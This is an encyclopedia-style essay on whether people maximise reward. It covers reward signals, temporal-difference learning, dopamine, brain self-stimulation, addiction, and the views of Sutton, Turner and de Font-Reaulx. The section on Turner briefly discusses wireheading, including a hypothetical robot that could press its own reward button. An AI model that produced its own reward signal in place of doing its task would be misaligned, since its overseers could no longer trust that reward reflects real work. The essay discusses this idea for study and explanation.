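# Do people maximise reward? Self-set goals, the pull of easy ones, and models of reward-driven agents

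## What it means to say that someone maximises reward

Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists use "reward" to mean anything that makes a learner more likely to repeat what it has just done. Food can reward a hungry rat, praise can reward a child, and a number can reward a computer program. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error from such numbers, and brain researchers have taken from it much of the mathematics they use to describe motivation. In that mathematics, an ideal agent collects as much reward as it can over the long run. Researchers disagree about whether people do the same. Hardly anyone doubts that reward changes what people do, but the claim that people pursue reward is stronger, and the claim that they pursue as much of it as they can get is stronger still.

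The disagreement over whether people maximise reward comes partly from the word "reward", which can refer to a quantity in a learning rule, a feeling, a scoring rule or a forecast.

### Signal, sensation, function and value

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, gives an everyday example that helps to distinguish these meanings. Someone goes out for pizza with friends after work and takes a bite. The taste releases reward in the brain, and a process that computer scientists call credit assignment picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, which include the thought that seeing these friends would be fun, the thought that the shop is nearby, and the decision to bite the slice when it is close to the mouth. Those thoughts will then come more readily in similar situations.

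The *reward signal* is a single, changing number that a learning system uses to adjust its behaviour. Someone eating need not notice it, but does notice the *reward sensation*, the felt pleasure of the taste. The two usually occur together. Turner writes that he does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signals, but he doubts that they are the same. This is an opinion, but ordinary life gives some reason to distinguish the two, since a person can scroll through a phone for an hour, and return to it the next day, with very little pleasure either time.

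The *reward function* is the rule that sets how much reward each state or action yields. For the pizza eater, it might give 5 for a slice on an empty stomach, 1 for the fifth slice and 3 for a good joke at the table. A programmer can write such a rule down, but nobody can find one by examining a human brain. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) describes two common ideas of what a human reward function would contain. One is a short innate list of triggers such as rich food, sex and bodily harm. The other is whatever a person has come to want for its own sake, which might include proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. Pizza with friends would be rewarding on the first idea because of the calories, and on the second because of the company.

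*Value* is the total future reward that an agent can expect from a state, with later reward discounted. Standing outside the pizzeria yields no reward, yet it has high value because of what usually comes next. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation reads:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

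Here s is the present state, r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, and E marks an average over the ways things might go. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 at the first step, 9 at the second and 8.1 at the third. To maximise reward is to make this sum as large as possible. A diner who refuses a fifth slice to sleep well may still be maximising reward, because she may be giving up a small reward now for a larger one tomorrow.

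### How a sound comes to predict food

A learner has to estimate values from experience, and it need not wait until the end of the story to do so. It can compare each prediction with the one that follows a moment later. The gap is the *prediction error*, which researchers write as δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The learner has just moved from state s to state s′ and received reward r. The first two terms are the reward it received plus what it now expects, and the last is what it had expected. A positive δ means things are going better than predicted. The learner then shifts its old estimate by a fraction of the error, from V(s) to V(s) + αδ, where α is the learning rate.

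De Font-Reaulx uses the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese worth a reward of 1. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1 to keep the sums simple, and nothing follows the cheese, so the next state has a value of 0. The mouse begins with no expectations, so V(sound) is 0. On the first trial, the cheese produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(sound) rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the mouse half expects the cheese, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V(sound) rises to 0.75.

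The start of the sound also produces an error. The silence before it has a value of about zero, because the sound comes without warning and most silences lead to no reward. When the sound starts, the mouse receives no reward but begins to expect one, so δ equals V(sound).

| Trial | δ when the sound starts | δ when the cheese arrives | V(sound) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
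| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Over three trials the surprise moves from the cheese to the sound. If the experimenter withholds the cheese on the fourth trial, the error at the usual moment of delivery is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and V(sound) drops to about 0.44. De Font-Reaulx in effect sets the learning rate to 1, which would raise V(sound) to 1 after a single piece of cheese. A lower rate is more suitable when cheese doesn't always follow the sound.

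Subramanian and colleagues trace this method back to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an older model of conditioning in which animals learn only when something surprises them. That rule compares the reward on each trial with the prediction for that trial and has no term for the value of the next state. The newer method adds that term, γV(s′), which allows a light that regularly comes before the sound to acquire value from the sound. In this way, a chain of signs can come to matter to an animal that at first cared only about food.

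Dopamine neurons in a monkey's midbrain fire a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a cue predicts the juice, they fire at the cue instead, and they fire less when the reward is worse than predicted (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017, *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*). The bursts therefore behave like δ in the table and unlike r, which is the same on every trial. The match is not perfect, since *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* (2023) found some dopamine neurons in rats that responded more when an expected reward failed to come and less when a reward came unexpectedly.

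### Repeating what paid and predicting what will pay

A learner can use reward in two ways. In *model-free* learning, it keeps a running score for each action in each situation and tends to repeat actions that have been rewarded. In *model-based* planning, it uses what it knows about the effects of its actions to predict where each course of action will lead, then picks the one it expects to bring the most reward. Suppose a friend mentions that the pizzeria has a new and terrible cook. A planner eats somewhere else that night, while a purely model-free learner keeps going back until several bad meals have lowered the pizzeria's score.

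The psychologists Adams and Dickinson showed the difference in rats in 1981. They trained the animals to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then they removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats would not touch the pellets. When they returned the lever, it no longer delivered pellets. The injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, even though they had never been sick after pressing it. The usual interpretation is that they combined a belief that the lever produced pellets with a new dislike of pellets, although not every psychologist accepts such a cognitive account.

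The following year Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned pellets with 100 presses cut back sharply once the pellets made them ill, while rats that had earned them with 500 presses kept pressing about as much as before. The longer training had apparently turned pressing from a planned action into a habit.

Reward explains the behaviour of both groups, but in different ways. The overtrained rat keeps pressing because pressing earned it pellets in the past, not because it expects to enjoy the next one, since it now finds pellets disgusting. The less practised rat does look ahead. But a creature that looks ahead might rank the outcomes it foresees by how much reward they contain, or it might just want some of those outcomes, such as food or company. The fact that people plan doesn't show which of these they do.

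### Three questions that people run together

The claim that people maximise reward combines three questions. Does reward train people? Do people aim at reward? Do people maximise anything at all?

As de Font-Reaulx points out, the reward number in the standard mathematics is both the signal that updates the agent and the target that the agent tries to achieve. This makes it easy to miss that the two roles are separate. A program can use the same number for both, but in a person the signal that teaches may differ from the goal being pursued.

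Alikaya and colleagues describe an experiment in monkeys that comes close to demonstrating dopamine's teaching role directly. The experimenters made dopamine neurons on one side of the brain sensitive to light, then showed the monkeys two pictures that promised the same juice. One picture also brought a flash of light to those neurons, and the monkeys learned to choose it. When the optical fibre was on the untreated side, they chose both pictures equally often. Activity in these cells can therefore change what an animal chooses, but this doesn't show that the monkeys wanted the activity itself.

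An *optimiser* is a system whose choices are well explained as making one quantity as large as possible, where that quantity is fixed independently of the choices. Without the last condition, any choice would count as maximising something. If a man orders a margherita, someone can always name a quantity that this order maximises, and could have done the same had he ordered soup. It also matters that there is only one quantity. Subramanian and colleagues report work on songbirds in which flashes of strobe light taught the birds to avoid a place but did not change their song, while bursts of noise changed their song but not where they liked to be. If human brains also contain several teaching signals that each affect different behaviour, then "the reward" is not yet a quantity that anyone could maximise. Someone would first have to specify how the signals are weighed against each other, and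 show that people's behaviour fits that weighting.

A woman has eaten with the same friends at the same pizzeria every Friday for ten years. Reward has plainly trained her, since she books the table without thinking about it. But if a device could give her all of the evening's reward at home, alone, and she turned it down because she wanted to see her friends, then she does not aim at reward. That leaves open whether she maximises anything. She may rank every possible evening by how much time it gives her with these friends, in which case she maximises their company. Or she may go because the place was good enough ten years ago and still is, without ever having looked for a better one. Her brother, who would gladly accept the device but switch it off after an hour because he had had enough, aims at reward without maximising it.

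### A test for aiming at reward

Someone who wants pizza and someone who wants the reward that pizza brings usually go to the same shop and order the same thing. To tell them apart, an observer has to separate the pizza from the reward and see which one each person pursues. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers "reward but no task completion" to "task completion but no reward". In his example, the agent would rather receive reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without receiving reward. This definition concerns only behaviour, so an agent can meet it without having an explicit idea of reward or searching for it. A person's sincere remark that she never thinks about reward therefore proves little either way.

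*Wireheading*, the extreme case of taking the reward without the pizza, means producing the reward signal directly instead of doing what normally causes it.

Turner's definition of "optimiser" is weaker than the one above, since the brother with the device might qualify even though he stops when he has had enough. The result of the test may also depend on whether people are offered the signal or the sensation. Turner supposes that most people, offered "pleasure but no pizza" or pizza without the pleasure, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry, and he concludes that people are usually weakly motivated by experience. His guess concerns a feeling, so it leaves open what people would choose if they were offered a learning signal they could not feel.

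There are four positions on whether people maximise reward. The strongest is that they do, and that they value friendship, ambition and pizza for the reward they expect from them. The reward hypothesis extends this claim to every goal and purpose. Turner's position is that reward trains people to want things like friends and pizza, and that they pursue those things rather than reward itself. A third position is that adopting a goal makes it rewarding to reach. The fourth is that people don't maximise anything, and instead keep a number of needs near tolerable levels or settle for the first option that is good enough.

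## The view that people maximise reward

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the most general form of this view in 2004. His *reward hypothesis*, which also appears in the standard textbook he wrote with Andrew Barto, holds that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that an agent receives over time. If Sutton is right, wanting a meal and wanting one's children to flourish differ only in what increases that number.

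### When one number can stand for a goal

People care about many things at once, so it isn't obvious that one number could capture them all. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when it can. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible sequences of events, and of gambles between those sequences. They prove that some reward function, with some way of discounting, reproduces the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. Four of these come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

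| Condition | What it requires | Who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Someone who cannot compare justice with mercy at all |
| Transitivity | Whoever prefers pizza to soup and soup to salad also prefers pizza to salad | Someone whose preferences go round in a circle |
| Independence | Whoever prefers pizza to soup also prefers a coin toss between pizza and salad to one between soup and salad | Someone whose ranking flips once chance comes in |
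| Continuity | If soup ranks between pizza and salad, some gamble on pizza and salad is exactly as good as soup | Someone who would not risk death for a pizza at any odds |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor | Someone who wants variety |

The four older conditions already guarantee that every history has a utility, u, with higher numbers for better histories. The reward for an event could then be the change in utility that it brings. But that change might depend on everything that happened earlier, and a creature with limited memory could not compute it. The fifth condition makes the reward depend on the event alone, so that the utility of an event t followed by a history h is:

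u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Suppose one future is worth 10 and another 4, and γ is 0.5. If a dinner worth 3 comes first, the totals are 3 + 5 = 8 and 3 + 2 = 5. The gap shrinks from 6 to 3, but the order stays the same. Now suppose a man likes pizza and curry equally but hates eating the same thing two nights running. If he eats pizza tonight, he prefers curry tomorrow. Discounting can't produce that preference, because the gap between the two meals starts at 0 and multiplying it by any γ leaves it at 0. He can still have a reward function if it depends on last night's dinner as well as tonight's, and Bowling and colleagues mention a similar repair for goals of this kind.

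The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that real people break the older conditions too. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so erratic choices don't prove that the goal behind them is incoherent. This is a fair reply when the choices are mistakes, but the completeness condition is harder to defend. A woman torn between two careers may be just as torn after one of them offers her another £100 a year, which suggests that she was unable to compare them rather than indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that reward functions can only encode goals without this kind of incomparability.

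The theorem shows that a reward function could describe a perfectly consistent person's preferences. It doesn't show that her brain computes that function, or that she has ever wanted reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since two functions with different numbers can express the same preferences. When the goal is simply to behave in a certain way, a reward function is trivial to write. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives +1 for each action that fits the desired behaviour and −1 for any other. A woman who cares only about her friends therefore satisfies the hypothesis as easily as one who cares only about pleasure, and some critics conclude that the hypothesis is empty.

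### One simple reward in a complicated world

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, propose that perception, memory, language and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve to maximise reward, and that even a very simple reward could produce them in a complicated enough world. This goes further than the claim, which they also accept, that for any behaviour one can choose a reward that it maximises.

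The main example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To keep hunger low through the winter, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember those places, and mislead other squirrels about them. The paper suggests that the choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent that received +1 for every round pebble it collected might eventually need to understand tides, persuade people to help it, and found a company. The paper also cites AlphaZero, a program whose only reward in Go was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody had rewarded it for either.

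They suggest that natural selection, which favours reproductive success, may explain the brain a baby is born with, and that trial-and-error learning from an innate reward may then explain how that brain becomes an adult's. That would be why someone with no interest in having children still enjoys food and company. But nobody has written down the human reward, whereas AlphaZero's programmers knew what its reward was.

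*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) uses entrepreneurs to make this point. A typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. A defender of the view that people maximise reward can count "calling" and "personal fulfillment" as rewards, but Glukhov replies that this leaves it unclear why only a few people find them in business. The obvious answer is that people differ in what rewards them. Testing that answer requires a measure of reward that isn't inferred from the choices it is supposed to explain. Neuroscientists have tried to find one.

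### A common currency in the brain

Somebody choosing between an early night and pizza with friends has to compare two very different things. In 2012 the neuroscientists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that the brain does this by converting every option into a common currency, a single scale of value on which the highest option wins. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends the idea partly by arguing that without a shared scale, a brain would need an exchange rate for every pair of goods. A hundred kinds of goods would require 4,950 rates, and the brain would have to revise many of them whenever one food spoiled.

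Brain scans provide more direct support. Sripada describes two regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where activity rises with the expected value of what people are offered. Both regions respond to food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and their activity predicts how people trade these things against each other. Although *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues against a common currency, it reports that activity in part of the prefrontal region tracks the rate at which people exchange money for a look at an attractive face. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) had people choose between a safe option and a lottery that was either shown on a screen or described aloud. A classifier trained to detect value from brain activity in the visual trials also worked on the spoken ones, and vice versa.

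All of this evidence is correlational, so activity that rises with value might guide the choice or merely accompany it. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, researchers switched off a neighbouring and partly overlapping region in rats, the medial orbitofrontal cortex, and the animals went on choosing between foods as before. Other regions may have guided those choices, but causal evidence in this area is scarce.

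Programs that learn without estimating the value of each action pose a further difficulty. They store a tendency to perform each action and raise or lower it according to the total reward that follows. After enough games of rock, paper, scissors, such a program plays each move a third of the time, and nothing in it represents how good "rock" is. Some researchers think parts of the human brain work this way. Sripada replies that the total reward still acts as a common currency while the program is learning. This may well be correct, but it helps the view less than it appears to, because a person who learned like this would have been shaped by reward without consulting it when she chose. That is close to Turner's position.

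### Ainslie's economy of thoughts

The psychiatrist George Ainslie goes further than most defenders. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024), he argues that natural selection is too slow to steer anyone's daily life, so people's goals must rest on patterns of reward. He believes that research on the common currency opens the way to "a reward-based economy of all mental life", in which thoughts, beliefs and emotions compete for a person's attention and each survives by the reward it brings. He cites an experiment in which people paid attention just for the chance to add up small numbers, although nobody told them whether their sums were right. Their attention followed the same law that describes how animals divide their effort between two sources of food.

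If a person can reward herself by thinking, why doesn't she do so all day? Ainslie argues that such reward depends on appetite, and that taking it too freely uses up the appetite. For example, a solitaire player could declare herself the winner at any moment, but she waits for the cards to come out because she remembers that cheating has always spoiled the game. On this account, people seek rare events they don't control, such as a win, a discovery or another person's affection, because these keep their rewards from losing value.

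Ainslie also denies that people weigh future rewards in the way the standard formula requires. He holds that they discount them along a curve that is steep at first and then flattens, which psychologists call hyperbolic:

present value = A / (1 + kD)

A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k sets the steepness. Let k be 1 per day, and suppose a runner's reward is 50 for drinking at a party and 100 for doing well in a race five days later. Ten days before the party, the drinking is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the race 100/16, or about 6.3, so the runner resolves to stay sober. At the party, the drinking is worth 50 and the race 100/6, or about 17, so he drinks. With a constant discount factor, his preference would not change as the party approached.

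Ainslie uses this to distinguish an addiction from an ordinary goal. Both bring reward through the same process, but an addict's preference for the drug is temporary, while a person still wants a goal after temporary preferences have passed. The theory explains well why people break resolutions, but it fails the fifth condition in the table, because adding the same ten-day wait to both outcomes reverses the order of preference. The runner pursues reward at every moment, yet he maximises no single sum over the fortnight. Ainslie's theory therefore gives more support to the claim that people aim at reward than to the claim that they maximise it.

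### Why this is not the same as hedonism

*Psychological hedonism* is the much older thesis that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham opened his main work on morals with it in 1789. Joseph Butler had already objected in the 1720s that much pleasure comes from getting something a person already wanted, so the desire cannot always be for the pleasure. For example, people enjoy eating with friends mainly when they care about them. A hedonist can reply that earlier pleasures created that care, but this explains where the desire came from without settling what the person now desires. The best-known modern objection is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies any experience on request.

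Someone can reject hedonism and still hold that people maximise reward, because hedonism concerns the reward sensation, while the reward hypothesis concerns a number that may have no feeling attached. Sripada defines value by its effect on decisions and sets aside its links with pleasure. For much of the twentieth century the difference between reward and pleasure seemed unimportant, because researchers thought they had found the place in the brain where the two were the same thing.

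### Electrodes in rats and people

In the early 1950s James Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into a pen, and sent a weak current through the electrode when the rat approached a certain spot. He more or less expected the rat to avoid the place, but it kept returning. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported what happened when rats could press a lever to deliver the current themselves.

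Olds later reported that a rat in a box with a pedal that did nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and at most about five times an hour after that. When the pedal turned on the current, the rate rose to 200 or more an hour. Some of his rats pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour and kept going for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats a short daily session in which they could press for food or for stimulation, and some pressed for stimulation until they were starving.

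An electric current excites any nerve fibres near it, and Olds and Milner never definitively verified where the tip of the first rat's electrode was. Modern methods are more precise. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, researchers used the light technique from the monkey experiment on mice and gave them two levers, one of which triggered five seconds of laser pulses. The mice soon pressed that lever far more than untreated mice did, and when the researchers switched the laser to the other lever for three of them, those three changed levers too. They showed no sign of satiety, whereas a mouse working for food stops when it is full.

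These animals come close to passing Turner's test for a reward optimiser, especially the ones that starved. But the stimulation also trained them, because each pulse strengthened the habit of pressing the lever. No rat went looking for the electrode before it had felt the current. The experiments don't show whether a rat that understood in advance what the lever did would have wanted to press it, and the early experiments didn't measure whether the rats enjoyed the stimulation.

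From the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of patients in New Orleans, who could describe what the stimulation felt like. In 1972 he and Charles Moan reported on a young man, known as B-19, whom they treated in a notorious attempt to change his sexual orientation. When B-19 was given a button to stimulate himself, he pressed it up to about 1,500 times in three hours, and he protested when they took it away. He spoke of pleasure and sexual arousal. But another of Heath's patients, a man with epilepsy who could choose between several electrodes, pressed most often for one that irritated him. It made him feel that he was about to recover a memory, and he kept pressing to bring it into focus.

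In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with chronic pain who found that the electrode in her thalamus produced erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

Her case fits Ainslie's account of temporary preference very well. But all these cases are weak evidence about people in general. The patients were few and seriously ill, there were no control groups, and nobody systematically compared how much the patients pressed the button with how much they enjoyed it. Nobody asked healthy people, before any stimulation, whether they would give up their ordinary lives for the button.

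### Addiction, and wanting without liking

Far more people have taken addictive drugs than have had electrodes in their brains. The two seem to act on related systems, since heroin and morphine make rats more ready to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. *Heroin and its metabolites* reports that this effect of morphine did not fade over several weeks of rising doses. An addict who loses his job and his marriage for a drug seems to have chosen reward over everything that normally brings it, but most users don't become dependent. In an American survey that James Anthony and colleagues published in 1994, dependence had developed in about 23 per cent of people who had ever used heroin and about 17 per cent of those who had ever used cocaine. A defender of the view that people maximise reward can say that the others had better rewards available, which is plausible but hard to check without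 a separate measure of reward.

Addiction also raises a problem for the idea that this reward is pleasure. In 1991 Lamb and colleagues let five volunteers with histories of heroin use earn injections by pressing a lever 3,000 times. Most worked for a dose of morphine so small that their reports of how they felt were no different from those on a placebo, but they would not keep working for the placebo.

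The neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains results like this by separating "wanting" from "liking". Liking is the pleasure of a reward. Wanting, in his sense, is a pull towards the reward. Cues can set it off, and it may not match what a person thinks is worth having. He and his colleagues measure liking in rats by filming the rats' faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

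In 1989 Berridge's group destroyed almost all the dopamine in some rats' forebrains. The rats would no longer eat unaided, yet they licked their lips at sugar as much as before. Mice with a mutation that gives them extra dopamine ran faster towards something sweet but gave no sign of enjoying it more. In a 2020 experiment, Berridge's group stimulated part of the amygdala whenever a rat touched a rod that gave it an electric shock. Some rats kept coming back to the rod. Facial movements are only a proxy for pleasure, but it is hard to believe that these rats liked being shocked.

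If people can work for things they don't enjoy, they aren't always maximising pleasure, so these findings are strong evidence against psychological hedonism. Defenders of reward maximisation can answer that by reward they never meant pleasure. On Sripada's definition, value is whatever scale the brain uses to select among options, and a strong pull towards a drug is a high value on that scale, however little the addict enjoys it. Ainslie can add that even painful things may offer a quick reward for attending to them, which would explain why people dwell on a grievance or return to a humiliating memory.

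These replies are consistent, but they require a measure of value that is independent of the choice itself. The man who says that he hates the drug and would pay to stop wanting it has two rankings, one in his cravings and one in his considered judgement. A defender who says that the man maximises value according to whichever ranking wins each time has to find that value in the man's brain before he acts. Otherwise "he maximised value" only repeats that he took the drug. Recordings from the ventral striatum and the prefrontal cortex might eventually provide such a measure, but so far they have mostly come from people choosing between snacks, small sums of money and pictures.

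### Whether science and love become mere means

De Font-Reaulx objects that if human reward consisted of signals from a short innate list of triggers, science and love would be worth pursuing only as ways of obtaining those signals. A mathematician would work on a proof for the sake of the meals and admiration it might bring, and a father would be devoted to his daughter only until something more rewarding came along. The best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced the signal. People generally treat behaviour like that as a disorder and can often resist it when they think about it.

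One reply is to add curiosity and attachment to the list of innate rewards, so that the mathematician doesn't need to be after food. This is plausible, since babies explore and cling to their parents without being taught to. But it answers only half of the objection. A father who spends time with his daughter to get an attachment signal is still using her as a means, and would have no reason to refuse the same signal from a machine.

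Ainslie's theory offers a better answer because it makes reward depend on its source being real and outside the person's control. A mathematician who persuaded herself that a faulty proof was sound would spoil her own reward, like a player who cheats at solitaire. She therefore has good reason to care whether the proof is correct, and a father has good reason to care whether his daughter actually loves him. This explains why people who want reward would still treat truth and affection as ends in daily life. It doesn't explain why a dying man cares what happens to his children after his death, when he will receive no reward, unless thinking about their future rewards him now.

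De Font-Reaulx agrees that people maximise something, but proposes that it is goodness, which he calls basic value, rather than reward. He suggests that a burst of reward is evidence that something is good, just as light on the retina is evidence of how far away a tree is. Someone who judges the distance from that light is making a judgement about the tree, not about her retina. Reflection can also change an estimate of basic value directly, as when someone reads that a doughnut contains 600 calories and wants it less. A reward signal produced by pressing a button would then be like an optical illusion, and a person who knew its source could discount it.

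Under this proposal, the father can love his daughter without treating her as a source of signals. But accepting it means giving up the idea that people pursue reward, if reward means a signal or a sensation. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that moves people to act in proportion to its size. Nobody has yet measured it separately from the actions it is meant to explain.

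## The view that reward trains people but is not what they pursue

De Font-Reaulx distinguishes the signal that teaches people from the thing they pursue. Turner made the same distinction four years earlier in *Reward is not the optimization target*, but he doesn't replace reward with another single quantity. On his account, people pursue pizza, friends, dogs and whatever else they were thinking about when they received reward.

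### How someone comes to want pizza

In Turner's pizza example, reward mostly strengthens the diner's thoughts about friends, the shop and the slice. It strengthens no thoughts about reward, because she isn't having any. After many such evenings, she steers towards pizza with friends in a wide range of situations.

Turner renames reward a "cognition-updater" to counter the suggestion that it must be desirable. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot works out what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but the robot has no reason to want that, because its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish. Similarly, a woman might read in a neuroscience book that seeing her friends sets off bursts of dopamine. That fact alone gives her no reason to prefer the bursts to her friends.

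Defenders of reward maximisation can answer that the thought "this will be rewarding" would have worked just as well for her as "this will get me pizza", so reward could have strengthened either. Turner replies that the same is true of anything that regularly accompanies reward. A robot that always tidies a blue room could in principle learn to pursue blue walls, but nobody takes this seriously.

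The comparison is less convincing for people than for robots. Turner accepts that when a learner has varied tasks, all of them might strengthen its thoughts about reward, while each task strengthens thoughts about itself only in its own setting. Few kinds of training are as varied as human life. Someone might eat pizza on Fridays, swim on Sundays and get presents on birthdays, and all of these are rewarding. People also notice pleasure, talk about it and look forward to it from an early age.

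If a diner does think "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", reward will strengthen that thought, and she will come to care more about reward. Turner sees this as the most direct route to wireheading, but adds that she would still be thinking about the shop and the slice. His conclusion therefore depends on how often people are thinking about reward when they get it. The essay gives examples but no data. Psychologists could collect some, for instance by following people who often dwell on coming pleasures and people who rarely do, to see whether the first group becomes more willing to take pleasure without its usual cause.

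### Why learning from reward need not end in addiction

Mathematicians have proved that some learning procedures are certain to end with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner argues that these convergence theorems don't show that people who learn from reward will eventually maximise it, because if the theorems applied to people, everyone would end up a drug addict.

One of these procedures, called value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. Suppose a woman's life at home brings a reward of 1 a day, and a drug that would bring a reward of 1,000 is sold a hundred days' travel away. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, staying at home for ever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The journey is worth 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 366, even if she gets no other reward on the way or afterwards. The updates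 first raise the value of the place that sells the drug, then that of the last stop before it, and after about a hundred rounds that of her home, at which point she leaves to get the drug.

Real people don't behave like this, and Turner argues that this is because the conditions of the theorems don't hold for them. A learner that has to discover the world by acting must try everything to be sure of finding the best course, and trying everything even once would soon kill a person. Most people never take the journey, so the drug never trains them. This defeats the argument that learning from reward must end in maximising it. But it doesn't show that people are indifferent to the rewards they know about, and they can learn about a drug from other people without taking it.

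Turner's second argument is that a process that selects whatever gets the most reward need not produce something that wants reward. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on the most genes, but it produced people who want food, sex and company and who use contraception. A critic of the essay replied that people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren, which further selection would strengthen. The two cases also differ because our ancestors had no concept of a gene and so could hardly have wanted to spread their genes, whereas most people have some idea of what they find rewarding. Turner claims only that selecting for something doesn't always produce a desire for it, and one counterexample is enough to show that. It doesn't show how often such a desire appears.

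He also has an explanation for why people who know about wireheading usually avoid it. A man who loves his dog can foresee that after enough sessions with a reward button he would no longer bother to walk the dog, so he refuses the button for the dog's sake. Turner concludes that parents should keep cocaine away from their children until the children can understand what addiction would do to them.

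This explanation drew an objection too. A man who can predict how the button would change him can also predict how much reward it would bring, and if he ranked his plans by reward, he would press it. Foresight would stop him only if he already ranked his plans by something else, such as his dog's welfare. The explanation assumes that reward teaches people to value dogs rather than reward, so it can't support that claim.

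### Are people reinforcement learners at all?

The main objection in the comments under Turner's essay is that people are not simply reinforcement learners with a built-in reward function. Much else happens in a human brain, so we can infer little about what reward does to a learner from the observation that people don't pursue it. For example, a boy may start looking after the family dog because his sister does or his parents told him to, before the dog has ever given him any pleasure.

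Turner replied that he doesn't claim people are purely reinforcement learners, and that a simple learning process can produce complicated behaviour. Another commenter pointed out that programmers still call a program a reinforcement learner even if it also learns to predict what it will see next and contains many kinds of fixed machinery.

The objection does not affect Turner's claim that most people are not reward optimisers. That claim holds if most people would rather have their friends than the reward, whatever made them that way. But the objection weakens his explanation, which is that people learn values such as caring about dogs through reinforcement learning. If imitation and innate attachment account for much of that caring, dog lovers are poor evidence of what reward produces by itself. Whether his argument holds for artificial agents is a separate dispute, and he has since revised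 his position on it.

Animals whose history of reward is known make better evidence, but Adams's overtrained rats support only part of the argument. They kept pressing the lever without pursuing the reward of eating, but they didn't value the pellets either. Turner's argument requires reward to produce something more flexible than a habit, so that a woman who loves her friends will find a new restaurant when the old one closes. In a 2023 note, he limits the essay to model-free methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act, although he thinks the main lessons also apply to agents that plan. People plan a great deal, and he says little in the essay about how strengthened thoughts become the goals of their plans.

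### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's theory, which he calls *evidentialism*, gives planning a larger role. People try to obtain basic value, which they can't observe directly, and reward signals help them to estimate it. In the formal version, θ (theta) stands for the hidden facts that determine how good each outcome is. The agent doesn't know θ, so it considers the possibilities and weighs each by its probability:

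estimated value = Σ P(θ given the evidence) × u(θ)

Here u(θ) is the basic value of the outcome if θ is true. Suppose a forager finds an unfamiliar berry that is either nourishing, with a basic value of 10, or harmful, with a value of −10. She thinks both equally likely, so her estimate of its value is 0. Suppose also that 80 per cent of nourishing berries taste sweet but only 20 per cent of harmful ones do. She tries one and it is sweet. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the berries are nourishing rises to 0.8, and her estimate rises to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so she wants more of them.

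Suppose that a friend put sweetener on her tongue beforehand. The berry would have tasted sweet either way, so the sweetness is no evidence, and her estimate stays at 0. This is why de Font-Reaulx thinks that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead. Pressing a button to produce the signal would deliberately create misleading evidence about the thing it wants, which would help it no more than pushing up the needle of the fuel gauge helps a driver who is low on petrol.

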